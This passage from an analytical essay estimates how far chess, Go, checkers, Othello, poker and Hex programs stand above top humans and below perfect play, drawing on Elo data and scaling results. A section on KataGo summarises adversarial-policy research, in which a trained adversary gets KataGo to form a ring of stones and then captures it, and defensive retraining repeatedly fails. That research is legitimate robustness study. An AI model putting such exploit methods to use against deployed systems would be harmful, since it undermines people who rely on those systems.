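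The Houdini series also gives a rough idea of how little search an engine now needs to play at Kasparov's level. If Houdini was rated about 3200 when searching 4 million positions a move, as hippke supposes, it passed Kasparov's 2850 somewhere between 256,000 and 512,000 positions a move. Stockfish can search that many positions in about a millisecond or less on the best current hardware.

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13 in fast games. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster over the same period. Better software was therefore equivalent to five doublings of compute, while faster hardware provided three. In Elo terms, hippke attributes 30–50% of the progress to hardware. The range is wide because the gap between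 the two versions is 631 points in Stockfish's tests against itself but only 379 on a list that includes many other engines.

Regan describes a more direct contest from 2014, in which an engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-older engine running on hardware fifty times faster.

Better software makes up for a larger gap in compute when both sides have longer to think. Stockfish 14 needs about 6 times as much time as Stockfish 17 to match it in ten-second games, but about 16 times as much in one-minute games. At the slower speed, the newer version is further ahead on the pair measure, and each doubling of time helps the older version less.

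Diminishing returns from extra thinking time therefore don't show that an engine is close to perfect play. Stockfish 8 gained very little from extra time at the longest settings hippke tested, yet by 2020 Stockfish 11 was about 150 points stronger at the same speed.

### Extrapolating to perfect play

Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, although nobody has proved it. *GOD’S CHESS RATING* (2021) points out that a perfect player would then have a finite rating, because opponents would sometimes draw and any score below 100% corresponds to a finite Elo gap.

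Random play gives a very loose upper limit on the rating of perfect play. If a game lasts 40 moves with 35 legal choices each time, and at least one choice always preserves the draw, a player who moves at random has at least a (1/35)^40 chance of playing perfectly. That player would be at most about 24,800 points below perfection. A player who chooses at random among three sensible moves, one of which is always correct, would be at most about 7,750 points below. If Carlsen, at his peak of 2882, was better than this second player, the rating of perfect play is below about 10,600. The true figure is presumably far lower, since many positions offer several moves that draw.

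Another approach extrapolates the gains from deeper search. Ferreira (2013) had Houdini 1.5a play 24,000 games against itself at depths from 6 to 20 plies, and found a gain of about 66 points per ply. Extending that gain from a rating of 2894 at depth 20 to a depth of 80 plies, by which point most human games have ended, gives a rating of about 6900. Extending it to 128 plies, the average length of games between computers, gives about 10,000. Both figures assume that each extra ply adds the same number of points, but the gains decline in nearly every series above.

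Allowing for that decline gives lower estimates. Under Laskos's rule, an endless series of doublings beyond 4 million positions a move would add only about 1,750 points in total, which would put the limit near 4950 if Houdini was rated 3200 at 4 million. In the forum thread *Estimated Elo Perfect Play* (2016), Laskos extrapolated the Komodo results to a limit of 4400 to 4800. Another contributor used no evidence about perfect play and got 4000 to 4800 by assuming that ability has a standard deviation of 400 points and that the whole range covers ten or twelve standard deviations.

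Estimates of the rating ceiling based on draw rates vary widely with the method of extrapolation. Jeremy Rutman fitted a straight line to the draw rates of humans and engines, and it reached 100% at a rating of about 5200. A reader of the chess news site ChessBase looked at how draws between computers increased with both rating and thinking time, and estimated a ceiling of 3700 to 3800. Engines of similar strength already draw nearly all their slow games from level openings, so Rutman's line doesn't fit them well.

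Frederic Friedel, co-founder of ChessBase, proposes a maximum Elo rating of about 4000 in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026). He argues that a strong enough player can steer any game to a draw, so even a stronger opponent can't win. This is a good reason to expect a ceiling, but he gives no calculation that puts it at 4000. Stockfish 15.1 was rated above 4000 on some lists in 2022, but that doesn't refute him, because each list uses its own reference point.

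Kominek's results show that such extrapolations can go badly wrong. He built a rating ladder for several versions of Stockfish by playing each one against itself while increasing the number of positions searched per move. The ratings of versions 10 and 11 rose past 4000 with no sign of levelling off, while those of versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off at around 3600. Yet he says Stockfish 15.1 would easily beat Stockfish 10 if both searched the same number of positions.

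He found that from some openings the newer versions could always hold a draw, even against a copy of themselves with far more compute. If the weaker side can always draw half its games, it scores at least 25% even if it loses the rest, so the stronger side's lead can never exceed 191 Elo points, however much compute it has. The older versions' ratings kept rising with more compute because the weaker copies kept making mistakes that the stronger ones could exploit.

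### Which perfect player?

Even a complete solution of chess wouldn't determine a perfect player's rating, because several different players could all qualify as perfect. One might choose at random among all the moves that preserve a draw, which in the opening probably include many that a grandmaster would consider weak. It would never lose from a drawn position, but it would often drift into a slightly worse one and give the opponent an easy draw.

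If a player that never makes a mistake drew 98% of its games against grandmasters with an average rating of 2700 and won the rest, it would score 51% and have a rating of about 2707. With the same results against engines averaging 3600, its rating would be about 3607. The 98% draw rate is invented, but the example shows that such a player could have almost any rating, depending on its opponents.

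A second perfect player could use Stockfish to choose among the drawing moves. It would keep up the pressure and win more often, without ever playing a move that loses against correct play. Against a fixed population of imperfect opponents, it might score far better than the first player, although the two would always draw with each other.

A third player could do even better against a particular engine by making an unsound move that the engine is known to answer wrongly. That player is no longer perfect and could lose to the other two. It could score best against Stockfish, yet lose to a random perfect player whom Stockfish can hold to a draw. No set of Elo ratings can represent all these results, because Elo describes each player's strength with a single number.

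### A ceiling for every player

Regan avoids choosing among perfect players by asking how high any player's rating could go. In *Estimated Elo Perfect Play*, he argues that a top engine could score at least 10% against any opponent. The engine would need to vary its moves slightly at random, since otherwise an opponent who knew it well could prepare a winning game and repeat it. Under FIDE's table, a 90% score corresponds to a lead of 366 points, so no player could be rated more than 366 points above the engine. (The formula 400 × log₁₀(0.9/0.1) gives 382.) The highest engine rating on a leading competition site was then about 3230, which puts the ceiling just below 3600.

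The figure of 3475 comes from Regan's statistical model of how well players' moves compare with an engine's. He notes that two simple versions of this comparison give very different estimates. Human players' average error per move falls in a straight line as their ratings rise, and would reach zero between 3200 and 3400. Some lists already rated imperfect engines above most of that range. Agreement with the engine's first choice gives a much higher estimate. Players rated above 2780 agree with it 57.5–60% of the time, and the rate rises by a little under 1.5 percentage points per 100 Elo, so it would reach 100% somewhere above 5000. But strong engines agree with one another only about 75–80% of the time, so excellent play can't require complete agreement. The model combines both kinds of evidence, and the 3475 figure depends on how it combines them.

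Regan kept his estimate of the rating ceiling at 3500 or 3600 in *truth from zero* (2017), after DeepMind's AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish, noting that Stockfish still drew almost three-quarters of the games. He has since argued that Stockfish 17 could score at least 25% against any opponent, which would mean no player could be rated more than about 190 points above it. That puts the ceiling in the 3800s, and he now considers 3500 to 4000 a reasonable range.

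Nobody can test these percentages against a perfect player, but a later engine beating an older one too heavily would refute them. This has already happened in very fast games, with five seconds a side. Stockfish 7 was 555 to 661 points behind Stockfish 15, depending on the openings, which corresponds to a score of only 2–4%. But Regan's argument is about tournament conditions, and weaker engines draw much more often in slow games. Peter Berger, another contributor to De Billoëz's thread, regularly plays the latest engines against the much older program Crafty from the normal starting position. He says that at classical time limits Crafty always draws at least one of the first ten or so games.

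Regan's 25% therefore seems plausible for slow games from the standard position, but too high for fast games or unbalanced openings. If the best engines are about 720 points above Carlsen's peak and at most 190 below the ceiling, they have covered nearly 80% of the room above human level. That share falls to about 65% if they could score only 10% against a perfect opponent.

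## Go: how far programs moved past the professionals

Before October 2015, no program had beaten a professional Go player on a full-size board without a handicap. Two years later DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had a program that *truth from zero* rates more than 1,500 Elo points above the best human players. This probably overstates its lead over people, because most of the evidence comes from games between related programs. The few recorded handicap games against top professionals suggest a lead of about two stones or somewhat more. A program that plays poor Go can still beat one of the strongest engines by exploiting a blind spot.

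In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They score by surrounding territory, and capture a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Black moves first, so White receives points in compensation, called komi. AlphaGo's evaluation matches used a komi of 7.5 points. The half point rules out draws, so draws don't compress Go ratings as they do in chess.

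### From AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Zero

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network for the original AlphaGo on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. The network then improved by playing earlier copies of itself, and another network learned from those games to estimate which side was winning. In October 2015 this version, now known as AlphaGo Fan, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. However, Brundage points out in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that Fan Hui won two of five informal games played at a faster pace.

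AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo Master then won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. In May 2017 AlphaGo played a best-of-three match in China against Ke Jie, the world number one, and won the first two games, according to Fortune's *Google’s AlphaGo Just Beat the Top Chinese Go Master Again* (2017).

AlphaGo Zero, announced that October, started with the rules of Go and used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes two training runs. The shorter took three days and produced a program that beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the time limits of the Lee Sedol match. The longer took 40 days and used a network about twice as deep. The ratings below come from games played at five seconds a move. GPUs and TPUs are processors suited to neural networks, and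 Google designs the TPUs.

| Version | Best-known result | Elo rating | Hardware when playing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 5–0 against Fan Hui, October 2015 | 3,144 | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | 4–1 against Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | 60–0 against top professionals, January 2017 | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, 2017 | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |

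The ratings predict results between these programs fairly well. AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points above Master, which implies 87 wins in 100 games. It won 89, although each side had two hours in that match.

### How self-play works

AlphaGo Zero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each of the 362 possible moves, which are the 361 points on the board and a pass. It also outputs a number between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win.

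A search then uses the network to look ahead. For every move in training it ran 1,600 simulations, each of which follows one line of play from the current position. At each step the simulation picks the move with the highest total of its average evaluation so far and a bonus:

bonus = c × P × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

Here P is the network's probability for the move, and the constant c sets how widely the search explores. The bonus favours moves the network rates as likely, but shrinks as the simulations revisit a move. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search includes the result in the average for every move along the line. After the last simulation, the program chooses its move according to how often the search visited each one.

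Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%. Most early simulations follow A, but a few moves later they run into a strong reply, and A's average value drops. By the end, B has 1,200 of the 1,600 visits, or 75%. The search has found a better move than the network's first choice without using a human example.

The program plays both sides of a whole game this way. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

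loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small term that discourages extreme settings. The winner is recorded in z, as 1 or −1, and v is what the network had predicted, so (z − v)² penalises bad judgements of the position. The remaining part penalises the network when its move probabilities, p, differ from the search's shares of visits, π. In the example, it would push B's probability up from 10% towards 75%. The next search starts from better proposals, looks further into the good ones and produces better targets in turn.

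The loop can continue as long as the search finds better moves than the network does alone. After 40 days, the search still added 2,130 rating points. AlphaGo Zero's final network was rated 3,055 without search, slightly below AlphaGo Fan, and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move.

### Past human level without slowing down

AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly throughout the three-day training run. After three hours the program focused on capturing stones, much as human beginners do. After 19 hours its play showed a grasp of the fundamentals, and after 36 it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee. The trend showed no obvious change when the rating passed the level of the best professionals, as one would expect, because their games were not used in training.

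The program learned Go in a different order from people. It found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, then dropped some of them for previously unknown variations. It was slow to learn ladders, long zigzag captures that people learn about in their first lessons. Within a day it played better than a network trained on human games, but it remained worse at predicting professionals' moves, getting 49% right against that network's 54%.

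AlphaGo Zero kept improving well above human level in its longer training run. It passed Master after 21 days, according to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*, and finished 327 points ahead after 40. Nearly doubling the training time therefore added over 300 points. That is a large gain, but it comes from one run and is measured against a closely related program.

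DeepMind then applied almost the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained a separate copy of the program, AlphaZero, for each game. They used 5,000 TPUs to generate the self-play games and 64 newer ones to train the network. The table shows when each copy passed an existing program and how the trained copy did in a 100-game match at a minute per move.

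| Game | Program passed | Time to pass it | Full training | Final match | Elo lead in the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish 8 | 4 hours | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws against Stockfish 8 | 100 |
| Shogi | Elmo | under 2 hours | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo | about 400 |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours | 34 hours | 60 wins, 40 losses against three-day AlphaGo Zero | 70 |

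These times can't show which game has the most room above human level, because the existing programs were at different distances from it. Chess programs had been improving for twenty years since Deep Blue's victory, while shogi programs had only recently started beating human champions. AlphaZero's small lead in chess therefore started from a much higher level, and draws reduced it further. In Go, its opponent in the final match was already far stronger than AlphaGo Lee. *Learning to Play* (2026) observes that AlphaZero came out slightly ahead of AlphaGo Zero in Go even though it didn't use the board's symmetry, which had given AlphaGo Zero eight training positions for each one played.

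### What the gains cost

More hardware helped the original AlphaGo, but with falling returns. Brundage reads DeepMind's tests, at two seconds a move, as showing that its Elo rating rose from about 2200 with one GPU to well over 3000 with 280, or about 100 points per doubling. Near the top, each doubling added less than half as much. The version with 176 GPUs, which also had 25 times as many CPUs, won 77% of its games against the version with eight GPUs. That is a lead of 210 points, or 47 per doubling of GPUs.

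The same tests covered the whole range from amateur to professional play without any change to the method. Brundage took this as a sign that people occupy a fairly narrow band of possible skill. Before the Lee Sedol match, he extended the trend from two seconds a move to about five minutes. This gave a rating of roughly 3500, which he considered about Lee's level, so more thinking time alone might have been enough for an even match.

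DeepMind gained much more by changing the method than by adding hardware. According to Okun, who reported on a summit held alongside the Ke Jie match, Master needed a tenth of the computation that AlphaGo Lee had used, yet its published rating was 1,119 points higher. At 47 points per doubling of hardware, AlphaGo would have needed more than ten million times its hardware to gain as much. That rate is unlikely to hold over such a range, so the figure only illustrates how poor a substitute more hardware would have been.

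Part of the improvement came from network design. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained four designs on the same set of AlphaGo Zero's games. A newer type of network with many more layers added over 600 points. Merging the network that proposes moves with the one that judges positions added about 600 more, partly because a single network takes less time to run.

Search still added 2,130 points to the bare network in the final program. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds during training, so five seconds would allow up to 20,000, which is about 14 doublings from a single evaluation of the position. Search therefore added roughly 150 points per doubling on average, though the last doublings may have added much less.

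### Why the ratings exaggerate the lead over people

A long chain of games, mostly between programs, connects AlphaGo Zero's rating to human ratings. Only ten formal games in that chain had a human player, five with Fan Hui and five with Lee Sedol. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues included those matches because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise have been "unrealistically high due to self-play bias".

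The bias arises because a program trained by self-play learns to beat players very like its predecessor. It becomes good at punishing its predecessor's particular mistakes, which a person may not make, so its skill against the predecessor can grow faster than its skill against everyone else. The same effect appears in chess, where newer versions of Stockfish lead older ones by more when they play each other than on a rating list with many other engines.

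Master's 60–0 result against professionals does little to settle the size of the gap. A player who wins 95% of games has about a 5% chance of winning 60 in a row, so the streak is good evidence for a lead of at least about 500 rating points. If we take Brundage's 3500 as the level of a top professional, Master's rating implies a lead of over 1,300, but a lead of either size would usually produce 60 wins or very close to it.

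### How many stones

Handicaps measure the gap in strength more directly. In a handicap game of Go, the weaker player places two or more stones on the board before play begins. Among amateurs, one extra stone makes up for about one rank. Silver, Huang and colleagues equate a one-rank gap with 230 Elo points, which gives the stronger player a 79% chance of winning without a handicap.

In 2015, AlphaGo could already beat older programs while giving them large handicaps. The single-machine version gave its opponents four stones and still won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. In *DeepMind reveals latest AlphaGo's shocking strength graph*, forum user pookpooi objects that AlphaGo still received 7.5 points of komi in those games, which made the true handicap closer to three stones.

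David Silver, who led the project, gave further figures at the summit in May 2017. AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan a three-stone handicap, and Master could give AlphaGo Lee the same. He warned that the programs might not be able to give people equally large handicaps. Okun relays an explanation from professional players, who had noticed that AlphaGo plays less sharply when it is ahead. It maximizes its chance of winning, regardless of the margin, and had beaten Ke Jie by only half a point the day before. An AlphaGo that starts three stones ahead may therefore let its opponent catch up, whereas a person would defend the lead.

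There are few handicap games between programs and top professionals. In January 2018 Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, gave Ke Jie a two-stone handicap and won. In December 2019 Lee Sedol marked his retirement with three games against the Korean program HanDol. He won the first with a two-stone handicap, lost the second on even terms and lost the third with two stones again. These results suggest that two stones was about fair for Lee against HanDol and possibly too few for Ke against Fine Art, but there are far too few games to distinguish a fair handicap of two stones from one of three.

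A handicap stone is worth more Elo points as players improve. AlphaGo Lee's lead over AlphaGo Fan was 595 points, or about 200 per stone. Master's lead over AlphaGo Lee was 1,119 points, or about 370 per stone, and pookpooi got almost the same figure by reading the ratings off DeepMind's chart. This is probably because stronger players waste less of an advantage, so a single stone decides more games. Between nearly perfect players, a tiny advantage would decide almost every game, so programs could gain hundreds of Elo points while the handicap they can give hardly changes. At 370 points per stone, AlphaGo Zero's lead over Master is less than one stone.

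Professionals had long guessed at the handicap they would need against a perfect player. Arbital quotes a remark that they put it at one or two stones before AlphaGo and at three or four afterwards, which fits the later games reasonably well. A guess attributed to the Japanese champion Cho Chikun holds up better, if it is genuine. A commenter in the forum thread *I, for one, welcome our new robot Go masters* (2017) wrote that Cho had "supposedly" said he would need four stones against God. After seeing AlphaGo Zero's games, the commenter feared Cho would need more.

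If imperfect programs can already give two stones, the fair handicap against the best possible opponent is presumably larger than one or two stones, but how much larger is unknown. As in chess, a perfect player in the strict sense might even do worse than a good program when giving a handicap.

### A weak program that beats KataGo

KataGo has been the leading open program since DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition. It also learns mainly from self-play. Volunteers supply computing power, and its developer, David Wu, keeps releasing stronger networks. KataGo's ratings have continued to rise, but they come largely from games against its earlier networks, so self-play bias applies to them too.

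KataGo also has a serious weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Wang and colleagues, describes a program they trained solely to beat it. This adversary learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than against itself. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings far above human level, though amateurs can beat the adversary.

The adversary's main strategy is to get KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surround the ring from outside. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses a large part of the board in one capture. A strong Go player who co-wrote the paper learned the method and won convincingly against several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

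More search time did not fix the fault. Wang and colleagues report that a stronger adversary could beat KataGo even when KataGo searched up to ten million positions a move, over 6,000 times as many as AlphaGo Zero searched in training. Silver, Hubert and colleagues had argued that this kind of search normally copes with a network's mistakes because it averages many evaluations and the errors tend to cancel out. But errors cancel only if some are too high and others too low. When the network misjudges the same ring in nearly every position searched, the average is wrong too.

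KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defense by training an existing adversary further against the December 2023 version of KataGo. The adversary won 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move. In February 2024 the developer added positions from the new attacks as well. After another round of training, an adversary beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, with KataGo searching 65,536 positions a move.

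The repairs did make the attack less reliable than it had been against the unprotected program, when the original adversary won almost every game. But KataGo had learned to handle particular examples more than the general principle. The later adversaries again captured rings, though in one case the ring was larger and more oblong, with different shapes inside it. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* notes that these shapes make little difference to correct play and that a person can easily deal with all of them. Neither repeated rounds of attack and repair nor a different type of network stopped a newly trained adversary.

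These games show that KataGo does not play perfectly, or nearly so, in every position. Because komi prevents draws, one colour would win every game under perfect play, and KataGo could lose with the other colour without making a mistake. But an opponent that alternates colours and wins well over half its games must be winning some that KataGo should have won. KataGo's mistakes are also basic, costing it whole groups that a competent amateur would have saved.

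The adversary's wins are much weaker evidence about the quality of KataGo's moves in ordinary games, where such rings rarely appear and its lead over professionals is not in doubt. A program can be close to perfect play in the positions that usually arise and far below it in others. Elo ratings don't show this difference because they give each player a single number. An amateur beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur, so no three ratings can predict all of those results. The ratings in the AlphaGo papers likewise reflect games against opponents who were trying to play good Go, none of whom had trained to find AlphaGo's faults.

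### Professionals since AlphaGo

Professional Go players have improved since 2016. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice. The professionals' decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Moves that nobody had played before in the same situation also became more common, and were more often good than in earlier decades.

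Copying explains part of this. Professionals can memorise a program's opening moves, and a measure based on a program's judgement rewards them for it even if they do not understand why the moves work. Still, anyone who thought of these moves could always have played them. Professionals had studied the opening for centuries and settled on sequences that AlphaGo Zero abandoned within days. Their level before 2016 was therefore not the limit of human play, and they could improve on it somewhat once they had a program's moves to learn from.

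## Games where the distance to perfect play can be calculated

Researchers have worked out perfect play for several games simpler than chess and Go. For chess and Go themselves, nobody has, so any estimate of the room left involves guesswork. In checkers, the strongest human player was perhaps within 60 Elo points of perfect play. In Connect Four and on small Hex boards, researchers have tracked programs as they improved from nearly random moves to perfect play. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about the same number of Elo points until the programs were close to perfect.

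### Marion Tinsley and Chinook

Marion Tinsley dominated checkers (draughts on an 8×8 board) from 1950 until shortly before his death in 1995. In *Marion Tinsley*, Schaeffer (1996) counts seven losses over those 45 years, in thousands of tournament, exhibition and casual games. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) gives three losses for 1950–1991, whereas the earlier count implies five. By either count, he lost well under 1% of his games.

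That record may make Tinsley look better than he was, because most of his opponents played for a draw and probably missed some of his mistakes. The program Chinook, which Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta began building in 1989, was a harder test. Tinsley won their first match, in 1990, by one win to none with 13 draws. In the tenth game, he warned Schaeffer that he would regret the move Chinook had just made. The program was searching twenty moves ahead and rated its position as better, but it lost. According to Schaeffer, it would have needed to search sixty moves ahead to find out why.

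Tinsley beat Chinook again in 1992, with four wins, two losses and 33 draws. Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues (1993), in *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search*, concluded that deep search alone would not beat human champions at games as complex as checkers. For a 1994 rematch, the group gave Chinook faster hardware, a much larger library of openings and more endgame knowledge. Tinsley withdrew because of ill health after six draws. Over the three matches, he won five games, lost two and drew 52.

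### How close Tinsley was to the ceiling

In 2007 Schaeffer's group proved that checkers is a draw with perfect play. The game has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, far too many to check one by one. Starting with one piece on the board and working up to ten, the group calculated the result of every position, which gave them a database of 39 trillion positions. They also searched forward from the start of the game until the lines needed for the proof reached the database.

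A proof that Black can at least draw must cover every reply by White, but it needs only one good enough move for Black in each position. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues estimate that the forward search covered about 10^14 positions, or one in five million of the game's possible positions.

Researchers call this a weak solution because it gives a strategy from the start of the game but not the result of every position. It doesn't necessarily show how to win after the opponent makes a losing mistake. Chinook already tried to encourage such mistakes. When several moves kept the draw, it preferred the one that a shallower search without the database rated highest, since a person was more likely to go wrong there. In April 1994 it beat Derek Oldbury, then the official world champion, with three wins, nine draws and no losses. In all three wins, it had already announced that the game was a draw.

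The proof allows a rough estimate of how far Tinsley was from perfect play. A perfect opponent would never have lost to him from a drawn opening. If it had beaten him as often as Chinook did, in two games out of 59, and drawn the rest, he would have scored 48.3%, which corresponds to a gap of only 12 Elo points. A perfect opponent that set harder problems might have beaten him more often. If it had won five times as many games, the gap would have been about 60 points. By comparison, the best chess engines are already about 720 points above Carlsen's peak.

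The gap is small partly because checkers players can make many inferior moves and still draw. Human knowledge of the game was also very good. When Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues compared the main lines of their proof with published human analysis, they found only unimportant errors in the human analysis. Less important lines contained more mistakes. While preparing for the 1994 match, the Chinook group checked a large collection of openings, mostly from the published literature, and corrected several hundred positions. In most of these, one side had missed a move that would have saved a draw.

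Tinsley was also exceptional, and there was somewhat more room above the other leading players. In early 1995 the American Checker Federation rated Chinook at 2712 and the next-best player, Ron King, at 2632. That 80-point lead corresponds to a score of about 61% for Chinook.

### Othello

In Othello, players place discs on an 8×8 board and turn over any of the opponent's discs trapped between their own. The game has about 10^28 possible positions, roughly twenty million times as many as checkers. In *Othello is Solved* (2023), Hiroki Takizawa announced a computer proof that Othello is also a draw with perfect play, which, like the checkers result, is a weak solution.

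In 1997 the program Logistello beat the world Othello champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0. If the starting position is a draw, as Takizawa's result indicates, Murakami must have made at least one losing mistake in every game. Each player makes about 30 moves in a full game, so that is at least one losing mistake per 30 moves or so. The true rate may have been higher, because this count leaves out any mistakes that Logistello didn't exploit.

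Murakami lost all six of his Othello games to Logistello, while Tinsley lost only two of 59 checkers games to Chinook. This suggests that there was more room above the best human in Othello than in checkers. However, six games against one opponent can't establish a champion's normal error rate, and the two programs may have been at different distances from perfect play.

### Exploitability in limit poker

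Even a perfect poker player loses many hands, because some cards are hidden and the deal is random. Researchers therefore measure the distance to perfect play in money. The exploitability of a strategy is the average amount it would lose per hand to an opponent who knew the strategy exactly and played the best possible reply. They average this over both seats to cancel out the advantage of acting last. A strategy with zero exploitability can't lose to any opponent in the long run.

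Exploitability is practical to calculate in two-player limit Texas hold'em, where the rules fix the size of every bet. It is usually measured in thousandths of a big blind per hand, the big blind being the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. A player who always folds loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, so the exploitability of always folding is the average, 750.

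*Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) reported a strategy with an exploitability of 0.986. The program found it by playing against itself. At every decision it kept a running total of how much better each alternative action would have done, and it chose actions with higher totals more often. The calculation took about 900 years of processor time, spread over 4,800 cores for just over two months.

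The strategy isn't quite perfect, but Bowling and colleagues argue that nobody could tell the difference by playing against it. Suppose someone plays 200 hands an hour for 12 hours a day over 70 years, or about 61 million hands. Luck makes the result of a single hand vary by about 5,000 thousandths of a big blind (one standard deviation). Over a lifetime, this leaves a margin of error of

1.64 × 5,000 / √61,000,000 ≈ 1.05

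at the usual 95% confidence level for a one-sided test. Even an opponent with the perfect counter-strategy would win only 0.986 a hand on average, which is within that margin.

Nobody can measure how far human professionals are from this ceiling in the same way, because calculating a person's exploitability requires knowing how they would play every possible hand in every situation, and a match reveals only a small sample. As in chess, a program fitted to one opponent can do better against that opponent than a perfect player would, for instance by bluffing constantly against someone who folds too often.

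### Hex from random moves to perfect play

These solutions don't show how performance improves with compute as it approaches perfect play. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this in Hex, where two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. There are no draws, and with perfect play the first player always wins.

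Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using AlphaZero, the self-play method from the Go and chess experiments. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by playing about 700 million games between them. He used MoHex, a program that can play perfectly on boards up to 9×9, as the ceiling and set its rating at zero, so imperfect agents have negative ratings. In 128-game matches against MoHex, the best agents won about half the games, as a perfect player would against another if they alternated who moved first.

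On each board, Jones plotted the best rating that any agent achieved with a given amount of training compute. The rating stayed near the level of random play at first, then rose in a nearly straight line and levelled off at perfect play. The rising part follows the formula

Elo = 510 × log₁₀(C) − 430 × b − 4,400

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training and b is the length of one side of the board. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds 510 points, or about 154 per doubling.

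The formula also gives the compute needed for perfect play. Setting Elo to zero gives

log₁₀(C) = (430 × b + 4,400) / 510

The base-10 logarithm of the number of operations needed is 8,270/510, or 16.22, for a 9×9 board and 8,700/510, or 17.06, for a 10×10 board. That is about 1.6 × 10^16 and 1.15 × 10^17 operations, so adding one row and one column requires seven times as much compute. Jones's program took just under three hours on one consumer graphics card to get within 50 points of perfect play on a 9×9 board. At the same rate, a 10×10 board would take about 20 hours.

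The number of possible positions grows much faster than this. Going from a 9×9 to a 10×10 board adds 19 cells, and each can be empty, black or white, so the number of possible arrangements is multiplied by 3^19, or more than a billion. Many of these could never arise in a game, but the comparison shows that the network learns patterns that apply to many positions rather than learning each position separately.

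### What a gain near the ceiling is worth

A rating close to perfect play in Hex corresponds directly to a rate of mistakes. When a perfect player moves first, it always wins. When it moves second, it wins only if the opponent makes a losing mistake. An imperfect agent d points below perfect play must therefore avoid losing mistakes in a fraction

2 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

of the games in which it moves first. On Jones's fitted line, an agent with a tenth of the compute needed for perfect play would manage this in 10% of those games, and an agent with half the compute would manage it in 58%. The last doubling before perfect play would remove losing mistakes from the other 42%.

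Jones found that a smooth S-shaped curve fitted the results about as well as a straight line, so gains may taper off shortly before perfect play. Below that point, improvement is steady over a long range. On the 9×9 board, the fitted line rises about 1,860 points between random and perfect play, while training compute increases about 4,400-fold.

This steady improvement also depends on choosing the right network for each budget. Individual training runs followed S-shaped curves and plateaued, so a developer who kept training one small network would miss the gains possible with a larger one.

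### Exchanging training for thinking

Jones also varied how many positions the agents searched before each move on the 9×9 board. He found that an agent trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well using about one-fifteenth of the compute to choose its moves. For example, an agent that searches 64 positions a move could play equally well with about four if it had ten times the training. No further reduction is possible once the agent searches only one position a move.

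Whether extra training is worthwhile depends on how many games the agent plays. Training ten times as much adds nine times the original training compute and cuts the compute used for thinking by 14/15. This reduces total compute if thinking across all games would otherwise use more than about 9.6 times the original training compute. More training is therefore better for an agent that plays millions of games, but an agent that plays only a few should think more instead.

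Jones was surprised that training compute and search compute were so easy to exchange, because he had expected search to need much less compute for the same improvement in play. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all the positions the agent might meet.

### Why a power law looks straight in Elo

Physicists Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros connected results like these to the power laws that researchers had found in language models. A power law means that multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies another by a fixed factor. The connection, which Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, set out, starts by giving each player a strength s. Player A's expected score against player B is

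s_A / (s_A + s_B)

so a player with three times the opponent's strength scores 75%. The Elo rating is 400 × log₁₀(s), plus an arbitrary constant. Now suppose strength is proportional to C^α, where C is training compute and α is a fixed exponent. Then

Elo = 400 × α × log₁₀(C) + constant

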